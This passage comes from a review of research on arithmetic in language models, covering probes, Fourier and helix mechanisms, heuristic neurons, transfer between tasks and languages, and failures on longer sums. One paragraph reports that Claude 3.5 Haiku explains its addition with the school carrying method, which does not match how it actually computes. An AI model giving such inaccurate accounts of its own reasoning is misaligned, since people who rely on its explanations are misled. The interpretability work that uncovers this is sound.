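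| Source of the vectors | 0 to 99 | 0 to 999 | 0 to 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95 | 62 | 52 |
| GloVe | 90 | 78 | 72 |
| ELMo | 98 | 88 | 76 |
| Character network with random weights | 97 | 87 | 84 |
| Random vectors | 16 | 23 | 21 |

Models trained only on text evidently learned roughly how large numbers are. BERT did worst of the pretrained models on the larger ranges, which Wallace and colleagues attribute to its irregular word pieces. They also trained a probe to add two numbers using BERT's vectors for them, and its typical error was 4.6 for numbers up to 99 and 68 for numbers up to 999.

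The network with random weights had learned nothing about numbers, yet it scored about as well as ELMo or better, so its probe must have learned to compute the values from the digits. The probes failed just outside their training range. After training on numbers up to 150, the BERT probe picked the largest of five numbers between 151 and 180 only 11% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing.

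These results are weak evidence about current models. Wallace and colleagues tested numbers outside any sentence, and they acknowledge that language models may behave strangely on such input. Their probes did the adding, not BERT itself. Later models can add without a probe. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave three of them all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J (2021) got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) examines how newer, large embedding models, such as those based on Qwen and Mistral, handle numbers inside full sentences.

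DistilBERT, a small, compressed version of BERT, learned some arithmetic but became much worse at language tasks. In *Overcoming Barriers to Skill Injection in Language Modeling*, Sharma, Muralidhar and Ramakrishnan (2022) trained it on 21,838 additions and subtractions, and its error, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell from 3.54 to 0.44. They then fine-tuned it on standard language tests. It scored 0, no better than chance, on judging whether sentences are grammatical, compared with 0.48 for ordinary DistilBERT. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, its score dropped from 81% to 36%, close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers.

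Learning arithmetic had overwritten weights that the model needed for language. To prevent this, Sharma and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

L(θ) = L_arith(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the original value of weight i, F_i estimates how much the model's general abilities depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages changes to important weights but leaves unimportant ones free to change. With it, the arithmetic error was about the same (0.44), while the grammar score recovered to 0.42 and the inference test score to 80%. Even a small network can therefore have both skills.

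### How GPT-2-XL adds

The scores show that models can add, but not how they do it. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, adds. They fine-tuned it on sums of numbers up to 260, in phrases such as "Put together 15 and 93". It then answered 99.74% of a separate test set correctly.

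They first looked at what the model would have answered if it had stopped at an earlier layer. Between layers 20 and 30 (of 48), this early answer was seldom exactly right but often within 10 of the correct one, and the later layers reduced the error. If the model had retrieved a memorized sum, one would expect the correct answer to appear all at once.

Each layer raises or lowers the scores of the possible answers, and in GPT-2-XL these changes formed waves along the number line. For 36 + 59, long waves raise the scores of all numbers near 95. A wave that repeats every 2 numbers favors odd ones, a wave that repeats every 5 favors multiples of 5, and a wave that repeats every 10 favors 85, 95 and 105. When the model adds the waves up, 95 has the highest score, though no single wave picks it out. Zhou and colleagues call these patterns Fourier features, after the mathematical technique for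 breaking a signal into waves.

They removed each kind of wave in turn and confirmed that the model needs both. Besides attention, each Transformer layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. Without the long waves from the feed-forward parts, accuracy fell to 35.9%. The last digit was still right, but the answer was often off by 10, 50 or 100. Without the short waves from the attention parts, accuracy fell to 78.4%, and the errors were smaller than 6.

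The short waves came from pretraining on general text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network from random weights on thousands of addition problems, it reached 94.4% accuracy, had no short waves and was often off by one. Pretraining made a much larger difference for the smallest GPT-2, which got 54.0% when trained from random weights and 100% when it started with pretrained number embeddings and all other weights random. Those embeddings already contained waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, presumably because people write numbers in base ten and use round ones more often.

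Zhou and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 add in a similar way, because all the models' errors on the same sums were multiples of 10. This is weak evidence, since a person who forgets to carry a 1 is also off by 10.

### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark went further and proposed a method by which the model could combine the two numbers. They found that GPT-J's vector for a number a is approximately a fixed matrix C times this list:

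B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair is the position of a hand on a clock with T marks. As a increases, the hand goes round while the first entry keeps rising, so the vectors trace out a kind of spiral, or helix. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding the angles of their hands. This is what happens with 36 + 59:

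| Marks on the clock | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

With perfect precision, the clock with 100 marks would be enough for this sum. But its marks are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the clock with 10 marks, the gap is 36°, so noise is much less likely to change the last digit.

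In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last token. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert this into scores for the possible answers. To check that the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's vector with the closest one that fits their formula. This had 86% of the effect of inserting the real vector, although the formula has only nine components.

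The explanation is weakest at the step that creates the sum, where Kantamneni and Tegmark know only the inputs and outputs. The model could use the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but they couldn't find this calculation in the network. The helix also described Llama 3.1 8B's addition less well than GPT-J's. For multiplication and whole-number division in GPT-J, it described the vectors less well than a generic summary of the same size did.

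### A collection of rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied nearly the same models but looked at individual neurons, the units inside the feed-forward parts. In Llama 3 8B, 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the network, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for most of the model's performance on each of the four basic operations.

Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range, so it helps with 226 − 68 = 158. Others respond when one of the numbers is even or lies in a certain range. For 36 + 59, the relevant neurons might include one for an even first number, one for sums in the nineties and one for sums that end in 5. Each changes the scores only slightly, but together they give 95 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues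 call this a "bag of heuristics".

The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applies to by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. This is good evidence that the model uses the rules, although the researchers chose which kinds of rules to look for and may have missed others that are harder for people to recognize.

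3,200 neurons are far too few to store a memorized table of the roughly half a million additions with whole numbers and a result of at most 1,000. But the rules are also imprecise. Nikankin and colleagues found that more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support. They had expected the model to fail on problems that few rules apply to.

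Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Anthropic's researchers approximated the model with a network of features, units that are easier to interpret than neurons, and used it to trace how the model adds 36 and 59. In one pathway, a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 leads to an estimate near 92. In a parallel pathway, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. The model doesn't carry the 1, because the tens digit comes from the estimate. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1, which it presumably learned from people's explanations.

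The approximation isn't exact, so Anthropic also intervened on the original model to confirm that the two pathways are separate. Almost no feature represented the complete answer before the last few layers.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is in effect detecting a wave with a period of 10, and one that responds to a range of results is detecting a wave with a long period. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with combinations of waves and kept about 75% of the performance. Waves may not explain the rest. Anthropic found features for sums that start with certain digits, which waves describe poorly, and Nikankin and colleagues consider the waves only part of the mechanism.

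Models probably use much the same mechanism for word problems as for bare sums. In Llama-3 8B, Cheng and colleagues located the calculation in simple story problems mainly in the feed-forward part of layer 18. Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer to bare sums from layer 16 on. However, in these experiments GPT-2-XL, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3 all represented each number as a single token. A model that reads numbers digit by digit has to combine the digits first and may well add differently.

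### Is a bag of heuristics reasoning?

Researchers disagree about what this means, even when they have studied the same models. Nikankin and colleagues think better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to how developers train and design models. Kantamneni and Tegmark see "striking evidence" that models trained on general text learn complex mathematical algorithms.

The school method of addition is one short procedure that works for any two numbers, and a person who understands it can explain why each step is correct. Sceptics argue that a collection of rules tied to particular ranges makes the right answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and GPT-J still gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. Such rules also give no reason to expect success on numbers longer than those in training.

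Transformers can do better than this. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small Transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out the algorithm it learned. They then copied its weights into a larger network, which they trained mostly on subtraction. The larger network reused the addition circuits for both operations. But they trained the small model specifically to add, whereas GPT-J and Llama learned addition as a by-product of predicting text.

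But the rules in these networks are mostly true. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always gives a number ending in 5, whereas "every" in a word problem doesn't always mean multiplication. Calling both "heuristics" makes them seem more alike than they are. The addition rules depend on the quantities themselves, so replacing 59 with 58 changes the answer in the right way. They also combine to handle sums that weren't in the training data, as they did in GPT-2-XL. People use similar shortcuts when they estimate a total and check the last digit.

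The second view seems closer to the truth for numbers in the range a model has learned to handle, where the network is calculating, even if its method is unfamiliar and it sometimes makes mistakes. The sceptics' objection is stronger outside that range. Neither view settles whether a model understands a word problem, since perfect addition would not have helped the solver that added 35 pear trees when it should have subtracted them.

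## Does numerical reasoning transfer between types of problem?

Researchers call it transfer when training on one kind of problem improves performance on another. For example, a child who can work out how many pens Jack has left can usually do the same with sheep, or fill in the missing number in a sentence about Jack's pens. A solver that has learned how quantities relate should be able to apply that skill to any problem with the same relations, while one that has learned which wording goes with which equation should improve only on problems with similar wording.

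Transfer between two datasets can also have less interesting causes. The datasets may contain nearly the same stories, or both may require addition, so a model that gets better at adding will improve on both without getting better at interpreting the problems.

### From one set of school problems to another

Patel and colleagues tested the easiest case of transfer, between two datasets of math word problems, when they were choosing a dataset to build SVAMP on. Graph2Tree got 82% right on MAWPS after training on ASDiv-A, and 73% right on ASDiv-A after training on MAWPS. They took the difference as a sign that ASDiv-A covers a wider range of problems.

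The nine-point gap exaggerates the difference, because MAWPS is also the easier test. Compared with training and testing Graph2Tree with RoBERTa embeddings on the same dataset, training on the other dataset lowers the score by about 7 points on MAWPS and 9 on ASDiv-A. Patel and colleagues don't specify whether the solver in the transfer test had these embeddings. If it didn't, the losses are only about 2 and 4 points. Still, ASDiv-A has only half as many problems as MAWPS, so the solver does seem to learn more from each of them.

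A solver that keeps around nine tenths of its accuracy between MAWPS and ASDiv-A may do so mostly because the same shortcuts work on both datasets, rather than because it has learned something general. Graph2Tree still scored low on SVAMP after training on both.

### Eight tasks with the same arithmetic

A harder test changes the form of the task. *NUMGLUE* (Mishra, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) starts from a story in which John has 5 apples and gives 3 to Peter. The same subtraction can be tested by asking how many apples John has now, by leaving a blank in "John has __ apples now", or by asking whether the story implies that he has 2. A person who can do one of these can do the others, but an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 gave inconsistent answers.

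NumGLUE, a benchmark by Mishra and colleagues, has about 100,000 questions in eight tasks, all of which need simple arithmetic or a comparison of numbers. The main solver, Ex-NumNet, extends a reading-comprehension model that handles numbers, and hand-written rules convert every task into a passage and a question. Mishra and colleagues trained a separate copy of the solver on each task and another copy on all eight together. The table shows the results as F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that overlap with the reference answer.

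| Task | Questions | Trained separately | Trained jointly | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with everyday facts | 404 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arithmetic with science facts | 1,620 | 37.8 | 37.5 | −0.3 |
| Comparing quantities | 807 | 50.8 | 58.0 | +7.2 |
| Word problems with a blank to fill in | 1,100 | 22.2 | 31.4 | +9.2 |
| Passages, answer is a number | 54,212 | 66.6 | 68.2 | +1.6 |
| Passages, answer is in words | 32,724 | 71.6 | 70.2 | −1.4 |
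| Whether one statement follows from another | 9,702 | 85.9 | 85.7 | −0.2 |
| Ordinary word problems | 1,266 | 12.2 | 23.2 | +11.0 |
| Average | | 43.4 | 46.8 | +3.4 |

Mishra and colleagues attribute the average gain of 3.4 points to the arithmetic the tasks share. But the gain is very uneven. Ordinary word problems and their fill-in-the-blank versions account for about three quarters of it, and four of the eight tasks don't improve at all. Most of the rest comes from comparing quantities, where the separately trained solver did about as well as always giving the most common answer, which scores 50.

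The two tasks that gain most from joint training are nearly the same. In one of the fill-in problems, Joan finds 70 seashells, gives some to Sam and has 27 left, and the blank is the number she gave away. In one of the ordinary problems, Joe has 50 toy cars and gives away 12. Mishra and colleagues took the two sets of problems from different published collections and removed ordinary problems that closely resembled a fill-in one, so near-copies probably don't explain the gains. But each task has fewer than 900 training examples, and joint training roughly doubles the number of short stories about people who find, buy and give away things. More problems of the same kind also helped the solvers that Liang and colleagues trained on Math23K, even the one without pretraining.

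The improvement might also have come from the around 38,000 questions about passages with numerical answers in the joint training, which could have taught the solver to handle numbers in general. Training on word problems and one other task at a time would separate the two explanations, but the published results include no such runs.

Familiar stories can't fully explain the jointly trained model's scores, because it evidently uses the question at least some of the time. When Mishra and colleagues trained a joint version on the passages and stories without the questions, it scored 19.1 on the fill-in problems and 9.5 on ordinary word problems, compared with 31.4 and 23.2 with the questions. The model is still very weak even with the questions, since people score 92.8 on the ordinary word problems.

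Better arithmetic could hardly have helped with the questions that depend on everyday facts. A solver needs to know that a die has six faces to say how many faces 10 dice have. Ex-NumNet got none of these questions right until Mishra and colleagues let it look up relevant facts, which raised its score to 7.4. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which had learned many such facts from the web, scored 21.5 after fine-tuning on all eight tasks. But it scored 14.2 on ordinary word problems, less than the jointly trained Ex-NumNet.

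Mixing tasks can even lower a model's score when it learns from examples in its prompt. GPT-3 scored 40 on ordinary word problems when the prompt contained examples of that task, but only 4 when it contained examples from all eight tasks. This is a poor measure of transfer, because a prompt has limited room and the mixed one contained fewer examples of each task. But if GPT-3 had only needed a reminder of how to add and subtract, examples from the other tasks should have worked nearly as well.

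### Training on invented numbers and stories

Mishra and colleagues used existing text, which makes it hard to know what the tasks share. Geva, Gupta and Berant (2020), in *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models*, had more control because they generated their training data with a program. They wanted to improve BERT on DROP, a dataset in which answering questions about a passage often requires counting, comparing or calculating. In one passage, a gallery opened in 2007 and another in 2008, and the question is how many years apart they opened.

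Most earlier models for DROP left the calculation to special modules, which could count only up to nine and add or subtract only two or three numbers. Geva and colleagues built GenBERT, which has a BERT encoder and a decoder with the same weights, and generates numerical answers digit by digit. After fine-tuning on DROP alone, it scored an F1 of 49.3, about 20 points below the specialized models. The researchers concluded that DROP has too few examples to teach a network arithmetic, so they gave GenBERT two kinds of additional training before fine-tuning it on DROP.

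The number data consisted of a million standalone problems, such as computing 517.4 − 17484 − 10071.75 + 1013.21, finding the largest of several numbers, or counting the days between two dates. The story data consisted of 2.5 million short passages with questions. To write each passage, a program filled in three to six sentence templates from a vocabulary of fewer than 100 words, while keeping track of who had how many of what. In one passage, a commander recruits 1,949 Polish families and a householder recruits 1,996 Japanese families, and the question is how many more Japanese families there were. GenBERT was also trained further on BERT's original task of predicting masked words, so that it wouldn't lose its ability to process English.

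Geva and colleagues then fine-tuned each version on DROP. They also tested each version on three sets of school word problems that need only addition and subtraction, without training it on such problems. The table shows F1 on DROP and the percentage of exactly right answers on the word problems. MTMSN is a specialized model of similar size.

| Training before DROP | DROP | AddSub | SingleOp | SingleEq |
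|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Numbers | 68.2 | 22.8 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Stories | 67.8 | 10.4 | 21.5 | 12.1 |
| Numbers and stories | 72.3 | 22.8 | 28.3 | 22.3 |
| MTMSN, for comparison | 72.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 32.5 |

This is real transfer, and at least for the number data it can't come from shared text, because that data contains hardly any. On DROP, training on the number data alone adds 18.9 points and training on the stories alone adds 18.5, but training on both adds only 23.0. If GenBERT learned different things from the two kinds of data, one would expect a much larger combined gain. It seems to learn mostly the same thing from both, presumably how to calculate with numbers and write out the result. Geva and colleagues call what it learns from them complementary, but that is true only of the last few points.

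The word-problem results support the same conclusion. GenBERT's score rises from 1 or 2% to between 22 and 28%, and nearly all of the gain comes from the number data. Adding the stories makes almost no difference. Since expressions without a story can't teach a model to read one, GenBERT must already have been able to set up some of these problems after training on DROP, but not do the arithmetic. Solvers that only produce a template don't have this problem, because they don't have to calculate the answer themselves.

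MTMSN was trained on DROP, which has far more questions than any of the English word-problem sets, and many of them ask how much more or how many in total. It still solves at most a third of the word problems, which were written for children. Calculation errors shouldn't matter much, because MTMSN leaves addition and subtraction to a module outside the network. Its low score therefore gives a rough idea of how poorly the ability to read a problem and set up the calculation transfers.

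The story data may be flawed as a test of transfer because Geva and colleagues took its 12 sentence templates from a corpus of school problems by Hosseini and colleagues, which is also the source of AddSub. The program removed the names, objects and numbers but kept the sentence patterns, which could have given GenBERT an unfair advantage on AddSub. That doesn't seem to have happened, since with stories alone, GenBERT had its lowest score on AddSub.

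GenBERT's accuracy also depended on the length of the calculation. No model in the comparison solved any problems with more than three terms. GenBERT's numerical training data included sums of up to four numbers, and it got over 96% of new synthetic examples right, so it could probably have done the four-term sums if they had been written out, but it couldn't assemble them from a story. Training on stories may have helped a little, because accuracy fell much less from two terms to three in the version trained on both kinds of data.

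GenBERT's gains seem to stay close to the skills it practiced. Geva and colleagues examined 100 of its errors on DROP and found that 43 came from questions that required a skill missing from the synthetic data, such as sorting, or that weren't numerical. On SQuAD, a reading test without arithmetic, it got 81.3% exactly right, compared with 81.1% for ordinary BERT. Numerical training therefore left its general reading ability almost unchanged, whereas arithmetic training made DistilBERT a worse reader. Within DROP, however, GenBERT's score on questions answered with a phrase from the passage rose from 67.3 to 74.5. Some of these questions require a calculation to find the right phrase, such as the name of the player who threw for a total of 45 yards.

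### From one language to another

Translating a word problem changes its words but keeps its quantities and equation, so translation is a good way to separate what a solver has learned about wording from what it has learned about the mathematics. In *Investigating Math Word Problems using Pretrained Multilingual Language Models*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a version of BERT pretrained on many languages, which tends to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings in different languages. They added a decoder and trained one solver on the Chinese dataset Math23K, one on the English dataset MathQA, and one on both. Before training, they removed the MathQA problems that need operations missing from Math23K, so all three solvers wrote equations with the same symbols.

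They also machine-translated three English sets of school problems into Chinese and corrected the translations by hand. No solver was trained on any of these sets. The table gives answer accuracy in percent.

| Test problems | Language | Trained on Chinese | Trained on English | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math23K | Chinese | 75.0 | 1.7 | 74.5 |
| MathQA | English | 3.0 | 77.1 | 78.4 |
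| AddSub | Chinese | 32.9 | 1.8 | 38.7 |
| AddSub | English | 13.7 | 5.1 | 20.8 |
| SingleOp | Chinese | 63.0 | 9.1 | 63.0 |
| SingleOp | English | 31.3 | 18.1 | 31.7 |
| MultiArith | Chinese | 50.5 | 2.0 | 45.8 |
| MultiArith | English | 17.8 | 2.3 | 20.0 |

In the first two rows, the Chinese solver gets 3% of MathQA right and the English solver gets 1.7% of Math23K right. These low scores can't be attributed to a failure to transfer between types of problem alone, because the language changes too. Math23K has Chinese problems for elementary schools, while MathQA has English problems for graduate admission tests.

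The translated sets isolate the effect of language, because the quantities in each problem stay the same. The Chinese solver keeps between a third and a half of its accuracy when the problems are in English instead of Chinese. On SingleOp, for example, it falls from 63.0% to 31.3%. This is a large loss, but the solver had never trained on an English word problem, so some of what it learned from Chinese problems did carry over.

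Changing the type of problem lowers accuracy more. The English solver gets 77.1% of the admission-test questions right, but only 5.1% of the English problems in AddSub. One AddSub problem is to find how many books Keith and Jason have together if Keith has 20 and Jason has 21. The Chinese solver does better than the English one on all three sets of English school problems. Tan and colleagues suspect that similarity of problem types matters more than language, and their last column supports this. Adding about 17,000 English problems of the wrong type to the Chinese training data raised accuracy by 0.4 points on English SingleOp and 2.2 on English MultiArith, but by about 7 on AddSub.

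The English solver's scores are among the clearest evidence that a high test score can come from patterns in one dataset. A solver that could reason through graduate admission test problems should also be able to add 20 and 21. MathQA is an extreme case because it has many near-duplicates. Its equations are also long, so a solver trained on it may have trouble writing short ones. But neither of these facts suggests that the solver works out how quantities relate.

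Tan and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on a single language had damaged what multilingual BERT knew about the others by keeping BERT's weights fixed and training only the rest of the solver. The Chinese solver then did worse on every English set (SingleOp fell from 31.3% to 21.0%), so fine-tuning didn't explain the poor transfer. Replacing BERT with XLM-R, a stronger multilingual model, changed the English scores of the solver trained on both languages by at most 4 points. In *Seeking Patterns, Not just Memorizing Procedures*, contrastive training on Chinese and English pushed a solver to treat the two languages alike, but little of this happened without such training.

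### Languages in large models

Only a year later, much larger models showed stronger transfer between languages. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems that people translated into ten languages. With chain of thought, the largest models solved many of them even in Bengali and Swahili. Each made up less than 0.01% of the pretraining text of PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. So little text is unlikely to have contained enough worked problems to learn from, so most of the skill must have come from other languages. The ability appeared only as models grew larger, which fits with the weak transfer in the much smaller multilingual BERT.

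Newer models have closed most of the gap on simple problems. *Large Language Models for Math Education in Low-Resource Languages* (Kishanthan, Thushalika and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 in English, Sinhala and Tamil, using six types of problem with 25 problems of each type. Fluent speakers wrote each problem separately in each language because translated problems can sound unnatural.

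Accuracy remained high in all three languages on problems with one or several steps of basic arithmetic, where Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect, but it often fell on harder types. GPT-4o's overall score dropped from 95.3% in English to 78.0% in Tamil, and its score on optimization problems, such as finding the largest rectangle with a given perimeter, dropped from 88% to 52%. However, DeepSeek-V3 did almost equally well on optimization in all three languages, and Gemini 2.5 scored 96.0% overall in Tamil. There were 25 problems of each type, so Claude's decline on optimization from 76% to 68% is a difference of two problems, while GPT-4o's is a difference of nine and harder to attribute to chance.

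All four models lost accuracy on problems with mismatched units. One problem gave a time as "2 ms". In English, Claude read this as 2 milliseconds and correctly answered 0.004 meters per second, but in Sinhala and Tamil it read it as 2 seconds and answered 4. The calculation was correct for the time it had assumed, and Kishanthan and colleagues describe the error as one of reading rather than arithmetic. A single example can't establish that this is typical, but it is what we would expect if models share calculation between languages but need a separate skill in each language for extracting quantities from a sentence.

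### Which operations help each other

The experiments with word problems don't show exactly what two tasks must share for one to help the other. Researchers can study this more precisely by training small networks from scratch on bare arithmetic. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2023) found that learning addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines and square roots together can improve performance on each. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) also looked for combinations that don't help.

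Researchers trained tiny GPT-style networks on nested expressions such as max(3, min(7, 4, 9)), with all results taken modulo some number n. For each task, they measured how large a network had to be to learn it. Finding a maximum or minimum was easiest, and addition was among the hardest. They then tested whether a smaller network could learn a task if it was also trained on a second one.

| Task to learn | Trained together with | Network size needed |
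|---|---|---|
| Addition, n not prime | Multiplication | 3.6 times smaller on average |
| Addition, n prime | Multiplication | No smaller |
| Addition | Alternating addition and subtraction | No smaller |
| Multiplication, n prime | Maximum | 3.3 times smaller on average |

Addition modulo n benefited from multiplication, but only when n wasn't prime. It didn't benefit at all from the task that mixes it with subtraction, which might be expected to help most because the two procedures are so similar. Both and colleagues explain this by what each task teaches a network about numbers. Modulo 20, for instance, an even number times any number is always even. A network learning multiplication modulo 20 therefore benefits from giving even and odd numbers clearly different vectors, and the same distinction is useful for addition. When n is prime, multiplication has no such regularities.

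They tested the explanation by shuffling the results in the addition table, so that each pair of numbers still had one fixed answer but the answers no longer followed the regularities of addition. Learning maximum and median alongside ordinary addition had helped a great deal, but learning them alongside the shuffled table made the table harder to learn than it was on its own. If the additional tasks had only provided useful general practice, they should have helped with the shuffled table too.

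In another experiment, they trained a network on addition and multiplication together and gradually removed the multiplication. It reached over 95% accuracy on addition, while a network of the same size trained only on addition stayed at about 15%. The vectors kept their structure after the multiplication was gone. This is much cleaner evidence of transfer than the NumGLUE scores, because the two networks' training differed only in the multiplication problems, which have different answers from the addition problems. The gain also resembles the one that Zhou and colleagues found from pretrained number embeddings in the smallest GPT-2.

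The shuffled table was also slightly easier to learn than real addition. The real table should have been much easier for a network that had learned how addition works, so the small networks trained only on addition may have been memorizing it. Networks of the same design learned a more efficient solution when they were trained on an easier task first. So whether a network memorizes or calculates can depend on what else it has learned, not only on its design or size.

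A similar task was useless here, although the fill-in problems appeared to help with the ordinary word problems in NumGLUE. The amount of data likely explains the difference. Each of those NumGLUE tasks had few examples, and a similar task could supply more. In this study, the researchers could generate as many expressions as they needed, so another task was only worth adding if it taught the network something new. They caution that their results come from small networks and artificial tasks and may not hold for ordinary language.

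### Arithmetic and other kinds of reasoning

Pretrained models of a more practical size also show signs of something shared between arithmetic tasks. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks, including GSM8K and tests of logic, time, space, causes and language. They had a model solve a question step by step and saved its vectors along the way. They then asked it to answer the same question immediately, and replaced the vector just before the answer with one of the saved ones. A minority of the saved vectors made the model answer correctly.

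Each probe was trained on one task to predict from a vector alone whether the model would answer correctly, and was then tested on other tasks. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen vector from a correct attempt above a randomly chosen one from an incorrect attempt, so guessing would score 0.5. The probes for Llama averaged 0.84 on new questions from their own task, 0.71 on a different task of the same type, and 0.65 on a task of another type.

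Probes transferred poorly between arithmetic and other types of problem. Llama's probes for the three arithmetic tasks worked better on one another than on any other type, where they averaged only 0.55 to 0.60. Probes from other types did about as badly on arithmetic. Transfer among the remaining types was mostly stronger, at 0.62 to 0.75, and Qwen showed a similar pattern. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that arithmetic needs calculation in several steps, so successful vectors on these tasks may have features that the other tasks lack.

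A simpler possible explanation is that the probe learned to detect whether a vector is about to produce a number. The three arithmetic tasks were the only ones with numerical answers, while the others asked for a letter or a choice such as true or false, so such a probe would transfer in the same way. A few arithmetic tasks with multiple-choice answers would help to decide between the explanations.

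Even if the probes detect something specific to arithmetic, it may not be a general ability to solve such problems. Mehrafarin and Konstas also combined the successful and unsuccessful vectors for each question into a single direction, and turned the model's vector toward that direction before the model answered. This raised Llama's average accuracy across the 25 tasks from 46% to 85%. However, the method uses the correct answer to sort the vectors, so each direction may partly encode that answer. When they instead used the average direction for a whole task, accuracy stayed at 46%, so what a task's questions had in common was not enough to solve them.

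## Do the models cope with longer problems and new combinations of steps?

Someone who can add three-digit numbers on paper can also add thirty-digit ones, because the procedure is the same for every column. If they can also look up what a letter stands for, they can find B when A = 1 + 2 and B = A + 3. A model that has learned these procedures should solve both kinds of problem, with occasional mistakes. But a model that has only learned what the answers to its training problems look like should struggle with out-of-distribution problems, those that differ systematically from the training examples, for instance in length or structure.

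GenBERT solved no word problems with more than three terms, and the rules that GPT-J and Llama use for addition give no reason to expect success on longer numbers. Researchers have mostly tested models on longer problems and new combinations of steps using bare arithmetic and invented symbols, because this lets them control what a model sees in training.

### Sums with more or fewer digits

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning*, fine-tuned BART on sums in which both numbers and the answer had three digits. They put spaces between the digits so that BART could process them one by one. BART got about 100% of new sums of this kind right and didn't seem to need many examples. They report 99% accuracy after about 1,600 examples, though elsewhere they give 68% for 1,920. They then changed the number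 of digits.

| Test sums | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A two-digit number in the question, three-digit answer | 50 + 170 = 220 | 15 of 1,500 |
| Three-digit numbers, four-digit answer | 500 + 600 = 1100 | 0 of 1,500 |
| Different lengths in both question and answer | 50 + 960 = 1010 | 0 of 1,000 |

Subtraction went just as badly, with 14 correct answers out of 4,000.

Wang and colleagues suspect that carrying and borrowing are the main difficulty. But many three-digit sums, such as 150 + 170, also need a carry, and BART solved those. More likely, it had learned a fixed layout with three digits in every position, which a number like 50 doesn't fit. Their logic task supports this explanation. After learning to evaluate formulas with 6 to 10 truth values, BART got all 2,200 formulas with fewer or more values right. The answer to these is always a single 0 or 1, so BART could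 handle longer questions when the answer's format stayed the same.

BART's results in the second row of the table may be excusable, because nothing in its training data showed that an answer can have four digits. But a child who had practiced only on three-digit sums would be unlikely to fail at 50 + 170.

GPT-3 did better without fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that it correctly added 12345678 and 87654321 to get 99999999, but when they removed the last digit of the second number, it still answered 99999999 instead of 21111110. They guess that its training data from the internet included the first sum.

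### Losing track of the digits

In *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause by first testing an even simpler task, copying a number. After fine-tuning on numbers of up to five digits, T5 could copy random numbers of up to seven digits. But it copied only 78% of five-digit numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 22222. GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, copied random 80-digit numbers almost perfectly but couldn't reliably copy more than about 30 repeated digits.

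To copy a number, a model has to find the next digit at every step. In 39432, it can find its place by looking for the digits it has just copied. In 22222, all the digits are the same, so it has to count or keep track of its position. Addition raises the same problem, since the model has to find the right digit in each of two numbers.

Qian and colleagues tried several ways to help models with sums of up to 30 digits, giving them examples of at most five digits. One was to label the positions, so that 2 2 2 becomes A 2 B 2 C 2. Another was to have the model write out the calculation for each column, including the carry. Both helped GPT-3 on short and long sums, and more detailed steps helped more. The fine-tuned models benefited less. DeBERTa got nearly all the short sums right and all the longer ones wrong, with or without the steps. A version of T5 that also recorded where it had copied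 each digit from scored 100% on sums of up to five digits and 0% on sums of six to ten. Training it on sums of up to ten digits raised the limit only to ten.

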